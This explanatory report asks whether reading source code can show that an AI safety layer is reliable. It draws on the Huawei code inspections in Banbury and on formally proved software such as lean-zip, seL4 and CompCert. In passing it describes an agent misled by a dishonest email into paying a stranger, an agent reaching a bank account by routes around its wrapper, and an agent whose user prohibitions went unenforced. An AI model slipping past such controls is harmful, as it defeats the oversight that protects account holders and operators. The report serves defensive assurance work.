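# Can reading the source code show that an AI safety layer is reliable?

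## What a safety layer is and what its code can tell an inspector

A safety layer is software that engineers place around a learned AI system to block or change harmful inputs, outputs or actions. A bank that lets an AI agent pay invoices might put one between the agent and the payment system. A company that runs a chatbot might use one to screen what people type and what the model answers.

Engineers build these layers in two ways. A rule-based wrapper follows rules a programmer has written in ordinary code, for example that refunds above 50 dollars need approval. A guardrail classifier is a trained model that scores how harmful text is, and the layer blocks text that scores too high. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) call these approaches "symbolic" and "neural" in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They say a rule in code can exclude an action altogether, while a trained model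 can only make it less likely.

That difference is close to the one between "foolproof" and "reliable". A foolproof layer never fails, while a reliable layer has a stated failure rate under stated conditions. For example, it might miss no more than one in a thousand fraudulent payment requests of the kind that the bank's customers normally receive. At that rate, it would miss about ten in 10,000, which may or may not be acceptable to the bank. The rate doesn't apply to requests that a fraudster has worded to get past the layer, because those aren't the kind that customers normally receive.

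### Code and weights

In ordinary software, the source code, which is the text programmers write, determines what the program does. If the code contains an instruction to refuse amounts above 500, the program refuses them.

The source code of a learned model describes how to train it (which data to read, how to measure an error, how to adjust after one) and how to run it, which mostly means multiplying and adding long lists of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, rather than a programmer choosing them one by one, and they determine what the model does. Two classifiers with identical code can therefore disagree about the same message because they learned from different examples. In *Accountable Algorithms*, a law-review article on oversight of automated decisions, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) conclude that reading the code reveals the learning method but not the decision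 rule learned from the data. Khlaaf and Ryan make the same point about design in *Verification of the learned model*, guidance on self-driving vehicles, where they write that design settles how systems learn "but not what they will learn".

Watching the training does not necessarily help either. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes between failing to understand the function a neural network ends up with and failing to understand the learning process that produced it. Even designers with full access to that process may not understand how their network learns.

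The code around a model is still worth reading. Khlaaf and Ryan ran a commercial bug finder over the C and C++ source of YOLO, a program that recognises objects in images. They found files that the program opened and never closed, possible divisions by zero in the training code, and many unchecked memory operations that could make the program load wrong but plausible-looking weights. Any of these could matter in a car, but fixing them all would not show whether the network recognises a cyclist at dusk.

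### Ten lines around a bank account

Suppose that a household lets an AI agent pay its bills. The agent may misread an invoice, or a dishonest email may persuade it to pay a stranger, so a programmer puts this invented wrapper between the agent and the account:

```python
import bank

def transfer(source, payee, amount):
    # Amounts are in whole dollars.
    if type(amount) is not int:
        return "refused: not a whole number"
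    if amount < 1 or amount > 500:
        return "refused: outside the limit"
    bank.send(source, payee, amount)
    return "sent"
```

Only line nine sends money, and the function ends before reaching it if a request fails either of two checks. Line five rejects any amount that is not a whole number, and line seven rejects any amount below 1 or above 500. So this function can't send more than 500 in a single transfer. The inspector can conclude this without knowing anything about the agent, including whether it is capable, faulty or working for a thief.

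Kroll and colleagues call a fact of this kind an invariant, meaning that it stays true whatever data the program receives and whatever state it is in. The invariants a program should have make up its specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do, which here is one sentence long.

Simple checks like these can enforce more rules than one might expect. Hong and colleagues took 126 requirements from three benchmarks for AI agents (an airline booking assistant, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records) and judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of them. Nearly all of the 93 needed only a simple check, such as a test on the arguments of a call. They then ran agents that had the rules only as written instructions. Depending on the model and the benchmark, between 20 and 78 percent of runs broke at least one enforceable rule. The researchers put the figure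 at zero with the checks in place. They did not measure this but inferred it, as an inspector would, from the fact that the code rejects every call that breaks a rule. A language model wrote the medical requirements, which account for 57 of the 126, so the share that a real hospital could enforce may differ.

### Inspection, testing, demonstration and proof

NASA defines verification as confirming that a system satisfies all its specified requirements, by "test, analysis, inspection or demonstration". For software, analysis can go as far as mathematical proof. Some of these methods support much stronger conclusions than others.

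Source-code inspection means examining a program's text, by people or with tools, to find faults or judge its behaviour. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial that set out design principles for computer security, explains why protective code needs it. Everyday use doesn't reveal a mistake that opens an unwanted path, because everyday users don't try such paths. Someone has to check the code line by line, which only works if the design is small and simple. The ten-line wrapper is small and simple enough, but most software isn't, so a clean inspection of most software is weak evidence that it has no faults. The Heartbleed flaw, which put most internet users at risk, came from a common programming error in code that anyone could read. Kroll and colleagues recount that an open-source review missed the flaw, which then went unnoticed for two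 years, and that the best commercial tools for finding that class of error missed it too.

Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and checking the results. It is limited by the number of possible inputs. Dijkstra (1970) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example, reproduced in Scenario Plus' *Classic Book Review*, is a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. However, *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that testing can prove a program correct when the tester can try every input.

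Reading the code can also make testing stronger. Kroll and colleagues note that if an analyst can establish from the code that a program treats a whole class of inputs alike, one test is enough for that class. The wrapper's code shows that it handles 501 and 5,000,000 in the same way, so a handful of tests (0, 1, 500, 501, a word in place of a number) covers it well. Nobody can identify such classes in advance for a guardrail classifier. Two messages that differ by a word may get different verdicts, so a thousand correct answers do not guarantee that the next one will be correct.

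A demonstration shows the system at work, usually on cases its builder has picked. If the wrapper blocks an agent's request to send 600 dollars, the audience learns that the wrapper can block such a request, but little about how often it will, because nobody in the room was trying to make it fail.

Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a program or model meets its specification for every input that the proof covers. The argument above about line nine is an informal proof of this kind. A machine-checked version would have to include every step, down to the definitions of "int" and ">" in the programming language. The result is valuable only if the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a false claim. By Rice's theorem, which Kroll and colleagues cite, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A sound checker therefore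 has to leave some correct programs without a verdict, and programmers who want a proof generally have to write their code with the checker in mind. A bug finder of the sort that missed Heartbleed offers no such guarantee, so the bug may still be there when the tool reports nothing.

Every proof also has a trusted computing base, which is everything the proof assumes is correct. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, list theirs in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. It includes about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and the hardware, which must be free of tampering and behave as the formal model predicts. The paper *seL4* also listed the compiler, which turns source code into a program the processor can run. For some processors the developers now verify the compiled program directly,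 so users of those processors no longer have to trust the compiler. The developers consider a short, explicit list an advantage because it replaces many thousands of lines that users would otherwise have to trust. For the bank wrapper, the list would contain the Python interpreter, the `bank` library, the operating system and the processor. Engineers still test programs that they have proved correct. Donald Knuth warned readers of some code that he had "only proved it correct, not tried it", a remark that the University of Washington (2014) passes on to its programming students.

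### Four gaps

Even a perfect reading of the ten lines leaves four questions open: whether the rule is the right one (the rule gap), whether money can leave by another route (the route gap), whether the program that runs is the one the inspector read (the build gap), and how a rule works once a trained model has to apply it (the judgement gap).

The wrapper approves ten separate transfers of 500 dollars, which move 5,000 in total, and the proof still holds because the specification covers single transfers, not totals. The household wanted to protect its savings, but the programmer specified only a limit per payment. A daily limit would be better, though it could still allow slow theft over a month. The developers of seL4 warn that even with a kernel as thoroughly proved as theirs, users may have expectations that the proved properties do not capture. Saltzer and Schroeder trace the difficulty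 to the goal of preventing all unauthorised use. This is a negative requirement, so showing that a system meets it requires anticipating every possible threat.

The route gap concerns everything outside the wrapper's ten lines. If another part of the program calls `bank.send` directly, or the agent has a web browser and the household's banking password, money can leave the account without the wrapper running. Saltzer and Schroeder call the remedy complete mediation, which means the system must check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. An inspector cannot confirm this by reading the wrapper alone, however short it is. He has to trace everything that can reach the account, which may be a very large program. The difficulty depends a good deal on the agent. An agent with three booking tools has three routes to check, but the general-purpose agents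 that Hong and colleagues describe can run commands and operate a screen and keyboard, so a complete list of their routes may not exist. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that concentrating on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat can produce false confidence in the whole system.

Other programs translate source code before a computer runs it. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described a compiler that produced a compromised login program with no trace of the compromise in any source code. He concluded that no amount of scrutiny of the source protects users from code that comes from people they cannot trust. The build gap can also arise by accident. Kroll and colleagues observe that one line can mean radically different things depending on the version of a single library it uses. If an update to the `bank` library made it count in hundreds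 of dollars, the wrapper would approve "500" and the bank would send $50,000, even though the wrapper's ten lines had not changed. The same article also raises a simpler worry about tax audits and airport searches, that officials may have applied a different rule from the published one in a particular case.

Now suppose the household wants the wrapper to refuse fraudulent transfers, whatever their size. No programmer can write "fraudulent" as a comparison with a number, so line seven becomes a call to a trained model that reads the invoice and returns a score, and the wrapper refuses any transfer that scores above 0.5. An inspector can still follow every path and prove that money moves only when the score is 0.5 or less. But he can't tell from the code which invoices will get such a score, because that depends on the model's weights. There are mathematical tools for proving things about networks,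 but as Khlaaf and Ryan stress, they need the requirement in mathematical form, and nobody has a mathematical definition of fraud.

A developer can get round this by changing the rule. Hong and colleagues found that code could not enforce an instruction that an airline's agent should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, because deciding what counts as asking takes judgement. They suggest that a developer could block the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", which any program can check. This rule is enforceable, but it is a different rule, and a customer who writes "I would like my money back" gets nothing. So a developer who closes the judgement gap in this way may widen the rule gap. The 500-dollar limit has the same problem when used in place of "refuse fraudulent transfers", since it allows a false invoice for 400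 dollars and blocks an honest rent payment of 900.

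## Britain's inspection of Huawei's source code

In 2010, a team of engineers in Banbury, Oxfordshire, began reading the source code of Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer that sells equipment to British telephone and broadband companies. Programmers wrote the rules this equipment follows, so the judgement gap doesn't arise. The engineers also had government backing, Huawei's cooperation and years to do the work. Few people who inspect an AI safety layer will have as much support or time, so the Banbury inspection is a good test of how much reading source code can show.

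### The centre and its overseers

Huawei became prominent in Britain in 2004 when it won work on BT's network upgrade, and it later sold to most of the other large operators. In 2010 the company and the government agreed how to manage any risk to national security, and that November Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC). *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015) describes the arrangement. Huawei owned and fully funded the centre, but the centre's first duty was to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and its managing director at the time had worked at GCHQ for 40 years. It employed 25 people in 2014 and 39 at the end of 2019.

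Huawei paid the inspectors' salaries, which gave them a conflict of interest. After a parliamentary committee asked for a review in 2013, the government set up the Oversight Board to monitor the centre's independence and competence. A senior GCHQ official chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government, Huawei, BT and Vodafone. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young audited whether the centre could work without interference from Huawei's headquarters, and the Board was satisfied each time that it could. GCHQ, and later its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), judged the centre's technical work.

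For years, Huawei sent the centre only part of its source code. According to the Board's *Annual Report 2020*, the centre discovered this after it first tried, in 2011, to match source code to finished products. A team at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and redelivered everything by the end of 2017. The Board's *Annual Report 2018* records that every new package contained more code than the one it replaced. The Board therefore reached its early, favourable conclusions when the inspectors had only part of the code.

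### Seven years of findings

The centre did two kinds of evaluation. In a product evaluation, it examined one product in isolation. In a solution evaluation, it tried to recreate an operator's network, with the operator's real settings where possible, and looked for weaknesses in how the products worked together.

The Board concluded that in 2014 the centre had met its duty to provide assurance that the risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". It reached the same conclusion for 2015, in its *Annual Report 2016*, and for 2016, in the report it published in 2017. The Board's tone changed in 2018. The table shows the work behind the other six reports, including the *Annual Report 2019* and the *Annual Report 2021*. The Board described the number of faults only roughly.

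| Year of work | Product evaluations completed | Solution evaluations completed | Faults | Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5 | 4 | Over 100 reports to Huawei's developers on code measurements and poor practices | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2015 | 10 | 4 | About as many per product as in 2014; three needed action in live networks | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2017 | 27 | 3 | "A significant number" | Limited assurance |
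| 2018 | 39 | 3 | "Several hundred" vulnerabilities and issues | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 42 | 4 | Significantly more than in 2018 | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | 24 | 5 | Wider problems similar to those of earlier years | No overall improvement in quality |

The NCSC attributed the increase in faults found in 2019 to the centre's growing skill and a few badly written components, so the increase doesn't show that Huawei's products got worse. The count depends on how hard the inspectors look as well as on how many faults there are, so a low count would have been ambiguous too.

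Many of the faults were elementary. The centre kept finding default passwords, weak cryptography, logic errors, and programs that could write past the end of their allocated memory, in parts that anyone on the network could reach. Some serious vulnerabilities it had already reported reappeared in newer versions.

The Board published the most detailed evidence in 2019, a comparison of two versions of Huawei's software for a 4G base station. Huawei had meant the later version to include all its improvements. The centre looked at how each version used OpenSSL, a widely used library for encrypted communication that programmers have to keep up to date because it handles data from untrusted sources. When software contains several copies of a library, a developer who fixes a fault in one has to remember to fix the others. The earlier version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, in four different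 releases, and 304 partial copies. The later one had six full copies and 17 partial ones, a great improvement, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating from 2006.

The centre also counted calls to memory-handling functions on a circuit board that deals with data from untrusted sources. Huawei's own rules required its programmers to use safe versions of these functions, which check that the data fits the space available. In the finished program, about 11 percent of the direct calls to one family of copying functions went to unsafe versions, as did 22 percent of those to a family that copies text. In several places in the source code, a programmer had redefined the name of a safe function so that it called an unsafe one. An inspector who read only the line containing the call would have approved it. The Board suspected that some of Huawei's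 programmers might be deliberately hiding poor code instead of fixing it.

In 2019 the centre found critical vulnerabilities in equipment that connects homes and businesses to the network. Huawei fixed them, but its repair added a command that switched off some of the product's other defences. A safety layer that changes often has the same problem, because every repair is new code that someone has to inspect. The centre also had more code to analyse because four operators in Britain ran five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station in 2019.

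The NCSC attributed the defects it saw to poor engineering and did not believe that they resulted from interference by the Chinese state. That judgement covered only the faults the centre had found. A deliberate weakness could look just like a careless mistake, and it would have been well hidden among several hundred accidental faults.

### From the source code to the installed program

The Board first limited its assurance in 2018 on the grounds that the centre could not trace the code it had read to the programs running in British networks.

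Developers use a compiler and other tools to turn source code into a binary, the file of instructions that the processor carries out. The binary depends on the version and settings of every tool, the libraries included, and sometimes what else is on the build machine. The centre found problems with all of these at Huawei. The build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds. Components with the same version number differed significantly. Some of the compilers were out of support, and some could produce different binaries from the same source.

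The remedy is a check called binary equivalence, which works like this:

1. The manufacturer hands over the complete source code and the build environment, meaning the compilers, libraries and settings.
2. The inspectors build the product themselves.
3. They compare their binary with the one that the manufacturer has released to its customers.
4. They account for every difference. A harmless one might be the time of the build, which some tools write into the file. The two binaries need to be equivalent, but they do not have to be identical.
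5. They confirm that the operators have installed the released binary and not some other version.

Step four can't work unless the build is repeatable, meaning that the same source and tools produce the same binary, apart from differences the inspectors can explain. If the tools add unpredictable differences, the inspectors can't tell which differences come from altered source code.

Cryptographic hashes help with step five. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 64 characters long. With a good modern function, any change to the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. Once the inspectors have matched a released binary to its source, they can record the binary's hash. An operator can then hash the file on each of its devices. If the result matches the recorded hash, the device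 holds the file that the inspectors checked.

A hash can't replace the earlier steps, because it shows only whether two files are the same, not what source code they came from. If a manufacturer publishes the hash of its own binary, customers can use it only to detect a damaged or altered download. If the inspectors' build is equivalent but not identical to the release, the two hashes will differ, so somebody has to explain the differences between the files before taking the hash of the released one.

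The difficult part at Huawei was getting a repeatable build. The centre began with four products. By the 2018 report it could rebuild one, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on versions of other software that they did not have. In 2019 the NCSC advised Huawei to rebuild its whole process from scratch. The centre verified eight builds that year, and in 2020 Huawei again supplied eight that met the standard. Huawei also promised binary equivalence for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The NCSC welcomed the progress on particular products but doubted in the 2020 report that it would last, because Huawei was still treating the work as a special project for Britain and not as a normal result of building software.

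Equivalence shows only that the binary was built from the source code the inspectors read. The Board warned that this link "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security". A faithfully built program contains all the faults in its source. The comparison can also miss a compromised compiler, as follows from Thompson's lecture on the subject. If the manufacturer supplies a compiler that secretly adds something to the program, the inspectors' own build will contain the same addition and the two binaries will still match.

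By 2019 the Board had a second reason for caution: the centre's findings had destroyed its confidence in how Huawei developed software. The NCSC said it could offer even limited assurance only because years of inspection had made the defects in the existing equipment fairly well understood. It expected to find new problems in products the centre had not yet examined. The operators had learned a good deal about their risks from the inspection, and they could fix particular faults or shield the weakest equipment from outsiders, but inspection couldn't make badly developed software good enough for anyone to vouch for.

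In 2020 American sanctions forced Huawei to replace components in its products. The NCSC feared that this would affect its ability to give enough assurance about some of the products, and advised operators to stop buying certain ones. The government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. The Board's report for that year said that Huawei had fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre had found and reported, but that quality had not improved overall. The public has seen no later report, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*.

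### How much reviewers miss

The Huawei inspections show how many faults the reviewers found, but nobody knows how many they missed. To measure how often reviewers miss faults, researchers need code whose faults they already know.

Edmundson, Holtkamp, Rivera and colleagues (2013) ran such an experiment in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*. They hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. The application was tiny compared with the software in a base station, but the reviewers were freelancers working alone, and a specialist team with its own tools, like the one in Banbury, should do better.

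What reviewers are told to look for also affects what they find. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard, Çalikli and colleagues (2022) asked 150 participants to review a code change that contained a vulnerability. They report that participants who were asked to pay particular attention to security were eight times as likely to detect it. Giving them a security checklist as well brought no significant further gain. A company's statement that its engineers have reviewed a safety layer is therefore more informative if it includes what they were told to look for.

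Adding reviewers helps, but they can still all miss the same fault. If three reviewers each had an independent one-in-three chance of finding a given fault, all three would miss it about 30 percent of the time (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3). In practice the chance is higher, because a fault that is hard for one reviewer to see tends to be hard for the others.

The overlap between two reviewers' findings gives a rough estimate of how many faults remain, by a method that ecologists use to count fish. If one reviewer finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. Together they have found 25, so about five are left. The method assumes that all faults are equally easy to find. In practice both reviewers are more likely to miss the hardest ones, so the true number is probably higher. If neither reviewer finds any faults, the formula becomes zero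 divided by zero and gives no estimate.

AI systems are now strong code reviewers. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *Project Glasswing* that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for auditing their code by hand. The model also found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a video-processing program, in a line that automated tests had run five million times. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, and the model could run programs to test for faults as well as read the code. Still, both faults were real and had been in public code for years.

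This makes source-code inspection much more useful for a rule-based wrapper. A developer can have a machine review every change, which should make it less likely that faults survive from one version to the next, as they did at Huawei. But the OpenBSD case should also lower confidence in earlier clean reviews, because skilled people had looked at that code for decades without finding the fault. Nobody knows what share of the remaining faults the new reviewers miss, and a better model may find some of them next year. A clean report from an AI reviewer is stronger evidence than one from a human reviewer, but establishing that the code has no faults would take a proof against a specification.

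Inspection can also catch faults in the controls around an AI agent. In April 2026, researchers who read the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, found that the agent did not always enforce prohibitions set by its users. Anthropic fixed the fault in a later release. The researchers could see the fault because the prohibitions were a rule-based control, written in ordinary code, but they had access to that code only because Anthropic had published it by accident.

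### Who may demand the code

Huawei, which wanted to keep selling in Britain, opened its source code to inspection under an agreement with the British government. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, gives public authorities a legal right to request source code, under conditions that depend on which authority is asking and what it is asking about.

Article 74 of the EU's AI Act lets market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products on sale comply with the law, demand the source code of a high-risk AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants. An authority must give reasons for its request and must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It must also have exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. Reading the code is thus a last resort, whereas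 it was a routine part of inspecting Huawei's products in Banbury. The authority must keep what it reads confidential.

This power will matter little until the requirements apply. The EU has postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

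Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The Commission may do so when the documents it has requested from the provider are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks, meaning risks from the most capable models that could affect the Union as a whole. It may appoint independent experts, and it can request access to the model through a programming interface or by other technical means, "including source code". Running a learned model will often be more useful than reading its code, since the code does not contain the weights. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026, although providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with their duties under the Act.

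## A compression program that was proved correct and then tested

The inspectors in Banbury could list the faults they had found in Huawei's code but could not rule out others. A proof can rule out a whole class of faults for every input. The compression program lean-zip, from early 2026, is a good test of how much such a proof adds in practice. An AI system wrote it and proved its central functions correct, and a researcher then spent a weekend trying to break it.

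Lean-zip does the same job as zlib, a widely used library for compressing data and later restoring it. Kim Morrison ran the project as an experiment at the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops the programming language Lean. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, describes the work in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). Claude wrote a readable version of zlib in Lean, which passed the library's existing tests, and then proved its main properties. A faster version, with a proof that it is equivalent to the first, was still unfinished in February. Claude had no special training in proving theorems and, de Moura writes, little human guidance. It needed about 660 working sessions, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026).

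### The theorem and how Lean checks it

The main theorem is about a round trip. For any data under one gigabyte, at any compression level, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. In symbols, for every piece of data d shorter than 2³⁰ bytes and every level n,

decompress(compress(d, n)) = d

Testing could never establish this, because there are far too many inputs to try, as with Dijkstra's multiplying circuit.

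A proof avoids the problem by reasoning about how longer inputs grow out of shorter ones. Take a toy program with two functions. `double` writes every letter twice, so "cat" becomes "ccaatt", and `halve` keeps the first letter of each pair and drops the second. The claim is that halve(double(t)) = t for every text t. The proof has two steps:

1. If t is empty, `double` returns an empty text and so does `halve`, so the claim holds.
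2. Suppose the claim holds for some text t, and put a letter x in front of it. `double` now returns xx followed by double(t). `halve` keeps one x and carries on with double(t), which by assumption gives back t. The result is x followed by t, so the claim holds for the longer text too.

You can build any text by adding letters one at a time to an empty one, so the claim holds for every text. Mathematicians call this induction. The proof for lean-zip is far longer, but it uses similar reasoning to cover inputs that nobody has tried.

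Lean is a proof assistant as well as a programming language, so it can check such arguments. Whoever writes the proof, human or AI, may use automated tools to search for the steps. Nobody needs to trust those tools, because they have to produce a complete proof in a formal notation, and a small program called the kernel, a few thousand lines long, checks that every step follows from the definitions or from earlier steps. Programmers have also written independent kernels in other languages, because a disagreement between two kernels exposes a fault in one of them. An inspector therefore has to read only the theorem, not Claude's proof, and decide whether it is the one he wanted.

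That takes some care, because the toy program satisfies its theorem even though it doubles the length of every text, and a program that returned its input unchanged would satisfy lean-zip's theorem. The round-trip theorem also doesn't cover damaged files or data compressed by another program.

The one-gigabyte limit is easy to overlook too. Proof assistants generally require a guarantee that each function will finish. When that is hard to prove, programmers often give the function a fixed number of steps, known as fuel, and have it return an error if the fuel runs out. De Moura explains that the limit bounds the fuel in Claude's proof, and that a human engineer would probably have removed it. Slides from Lean (2026), presented in June, give a version of the theorem with no fixed limit. The caller chooses a maximum output size, and the theorem covers any data that fits within it.

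### A hundred million runs

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), Kiran Gopinathan describes testing lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs to find crashes and errors. A Claude agent did the fuzzing. Gopinathan first removed every theorem, specification and page of documentation from the code, because an agent that knew the code had been proved correct might have given up early. Gopinathan also removed the optional links to the original C library, which left only the code written in Lean.

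The agent ran 16 fuzzers at once for about 19 hours. They covered six parts of the program, including compression, decompression and archive extraction. The agent also added tools that detect memory errors while a program runs, and wrote 48 test files by hand, modelled on past vulnerabilities in zlib. The fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times. They found no memory faults in the verified application code, but found two faults outside it.

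The more serious fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that handles jobs such as reserving memory for compiled Lean programs. When a program asked for an enormous block of memory, the runtime's calculation of the total size exceeded the largest number it could hold and wrapped round to a small one. The runtime then reserved only a few bytes, and the program could write far past the end of them. The fault affected every version of Lean up to that time. The *Lean Language Reference* (2026) lists a fix in a release of 14 April, after which such a request produces an out-of-memory error.

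The second fault was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of a ZIP file. Nobody had proved anything about this parser. Each header gives a size for the contents, and the parser requested that much memory without checking it against the size of the actual file. A small file with a false header could therefore crash the program, which security engineers call a denial of service. The ordinary `unzip` program does this check.

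Neither fault contradicts the theorem, which relates a function that compresses data to one that decompresses it. The parser is separate code, and the runtime is part of the trusted computing base, which the proof assumes is correct.

Programmers who discussed the post online objected to its title for this reason. The title suggests that Lean accepted a false proof, but Gopinathan found no errors in the proofs and acknowledges that both faults lay outside what they cover. The objection is fair, although Lean's publicity was no more careful. De Moura (2026) wrote in *Lean*, the slides for a talk in March, that the AI had proved the code correct: "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." Users run the whole program, and an attacker who gets in through the runtime can do as much damage as one who gets in through the decompressor. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a safety layer is in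 the same position.

The clean result for the proved code, though impressive, is weaker evidence for the theorem's value than it seems. The fuzzing tools tested for crashes and memory errors, whereas the theorem is about returning the right data. Lean's type system, which restricts what a program may do with each piece of data, prevents many memory errors even in programs without theorems. The testing agent, which did not know about the proofs, credited the type system with the result. Gopinathan reports no comparison with an unproved Lean program, so the test does not show how much of the robustness came from the proofs and how much from the language.

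### Faults in older proved software

CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, has a longer record. Its developers used Coq, another proof assistant, to prove that a compiled program behaves as its source code requires. Gopinathan recalls that when Yang and colleagues fuzzed CompCert for a 2011 study, they found bugs in the unverified front end, which reads the source code, but none in the verified stages that optimise the program.

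*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines everything that CompCert's proof assumes. The proof covers the compiler only up to the point where it produces a list of processor instructions. Unverified code then writes each instruction out as text for another tool to process. In one offshoot of CompCert, this code wrote "and" where the list had "nand", which gives the opposite result. In CompCert itself, it wrote the inputs of an arithmetic instruction in the wrong order. Both faults went unnoticed because programs seldom use these instructions, and the developers found the first by compiling randomly generated programs. A third fault, in the code for copying blocks of memory, could produce incorrect programs on four types of processor without any warning.

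Some of the errors had done no harm yet. For the proof, the developers had to describe which registers (the processor's small, fast storage slots) each operation overwrites, and several of these descriptions were wrong. It seems that no program came out wrong, because CompCert did not keep anything important in those registers. But a programmer could have added an optimisation that did, and the compiler could then have generated faulty programs even though the optimisation had a valid proof, because that proof would have relied on a false description.

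Coq itself has also had about one critical bug a year on average. Monniaux and Boulmé think it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers would accidentally trigger such a bug in a way that let through a bad optimisation and escaped both inspection and testing.

Two programs that have each been proved correct may still not work together. De Moura argues that components are certain to work together if they are proved against a shared specification. The developers of seL4, the proved operating-system kernel, could not be sure of meeting that condition when they considered using CompCert. Gernot Heiser, who leads seL4's design, pointed out that the two projects use different logics and that nobody could be certain they make the same assumptions about the meaning of C.

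Engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, had verified a library of basic data structures that much of its security software depends on. They used bounded model checking, in which a tool searches for any possible execution, up to a size limit, that breaks the conditions in the specifications. If there is none, the conditions hold within that limit. For *Verifying Verified Code* (2021), Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year adapting all 169 of Amazon's proofs to a second tool of this kind, and most of them to two others. They found no new bugs in the library, but they found multiple errors in the specifications.

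One specification defined what counts as a valid buffer, a block of memory that holds data. It checked the length of the data instead of the buffer's capacity, so it accepted a buffer whose recorded capacity was above zero but which had no memory allocated. When the researchers reported this, Amazon began a large review of its code and found many related problems. A simplified stand-in for a function that deletes table entries did not reduce the count of entries, which hid a mistake in another specification.

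The strangest error was a check that applied only under an impossible condition. Suppose someone proved that the bank wrapper refuses every transfer that is both below 1 dollar and above 500. No such transfer exists, so this is true of any program, even one that sends all the household's money to a thief. The flaw in Amazon's check may have gone unnoticed for several years. Its engineers measured which lines of code their proofs exercised, but they couldn't detect the problem that way.

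Priya and colleagues found the errors partly with automated checks and partly by reading the specifications, and they do not know how many remain. So even with a proof, someone still has to read the specification, with the same risk of overlooking a mistake as in Banbury. This is much easier when the specification is as short as lean-zip's theorem.

### When compiled code departs from the logic

A theorem in Lean is about a program's logical definition, but a computer runs compiled code. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, describes a case where the two differed. Given a request for one byte at a position extremely far past the end of a string, a function that extracts part of the string should return an empty string according to its logical definition, but the compiled code returned the entire original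 string.

The company's engineers combined both results in one proof and derived a contradiction, that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so they could then write a few lines that "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, which had taken mathematicians more than 350 years, and Lean marked them as correct.

The false proof depends on an optional command, `native_decide`, and not on a fault in the kernel. The command runs compiled code and adds the result to the proof as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone who has Lean list the theorem's axioms will see the extra one. Lean's developers had already made these additions easier to spot. In February, *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) announced that each such computation would appear as its own axiom. Proofs that do not use the command are unaffected.

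The mismatch still matters to anyone who runs a compiled program. A wrapper that used this function might refuse a request according to its proved definition but allow the same request once compiled, and a list of the theorem's axioms would not reveal the difference. This is another example of the build gap, and it would occur without any error by the wrapper's programmer. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the mismatch within five days.

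Lean's kernel also had a fault that summer. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. The proof exploited a bug in how the kernel handled one kind of definition. Three days later Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of that report, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026). A kernel fault is more serious than a compiler mismatch because every proof relies on the kernel. However, developers can automatically recheck old proofs with the corrected kernel, which is far less work than repeating a human inspection.

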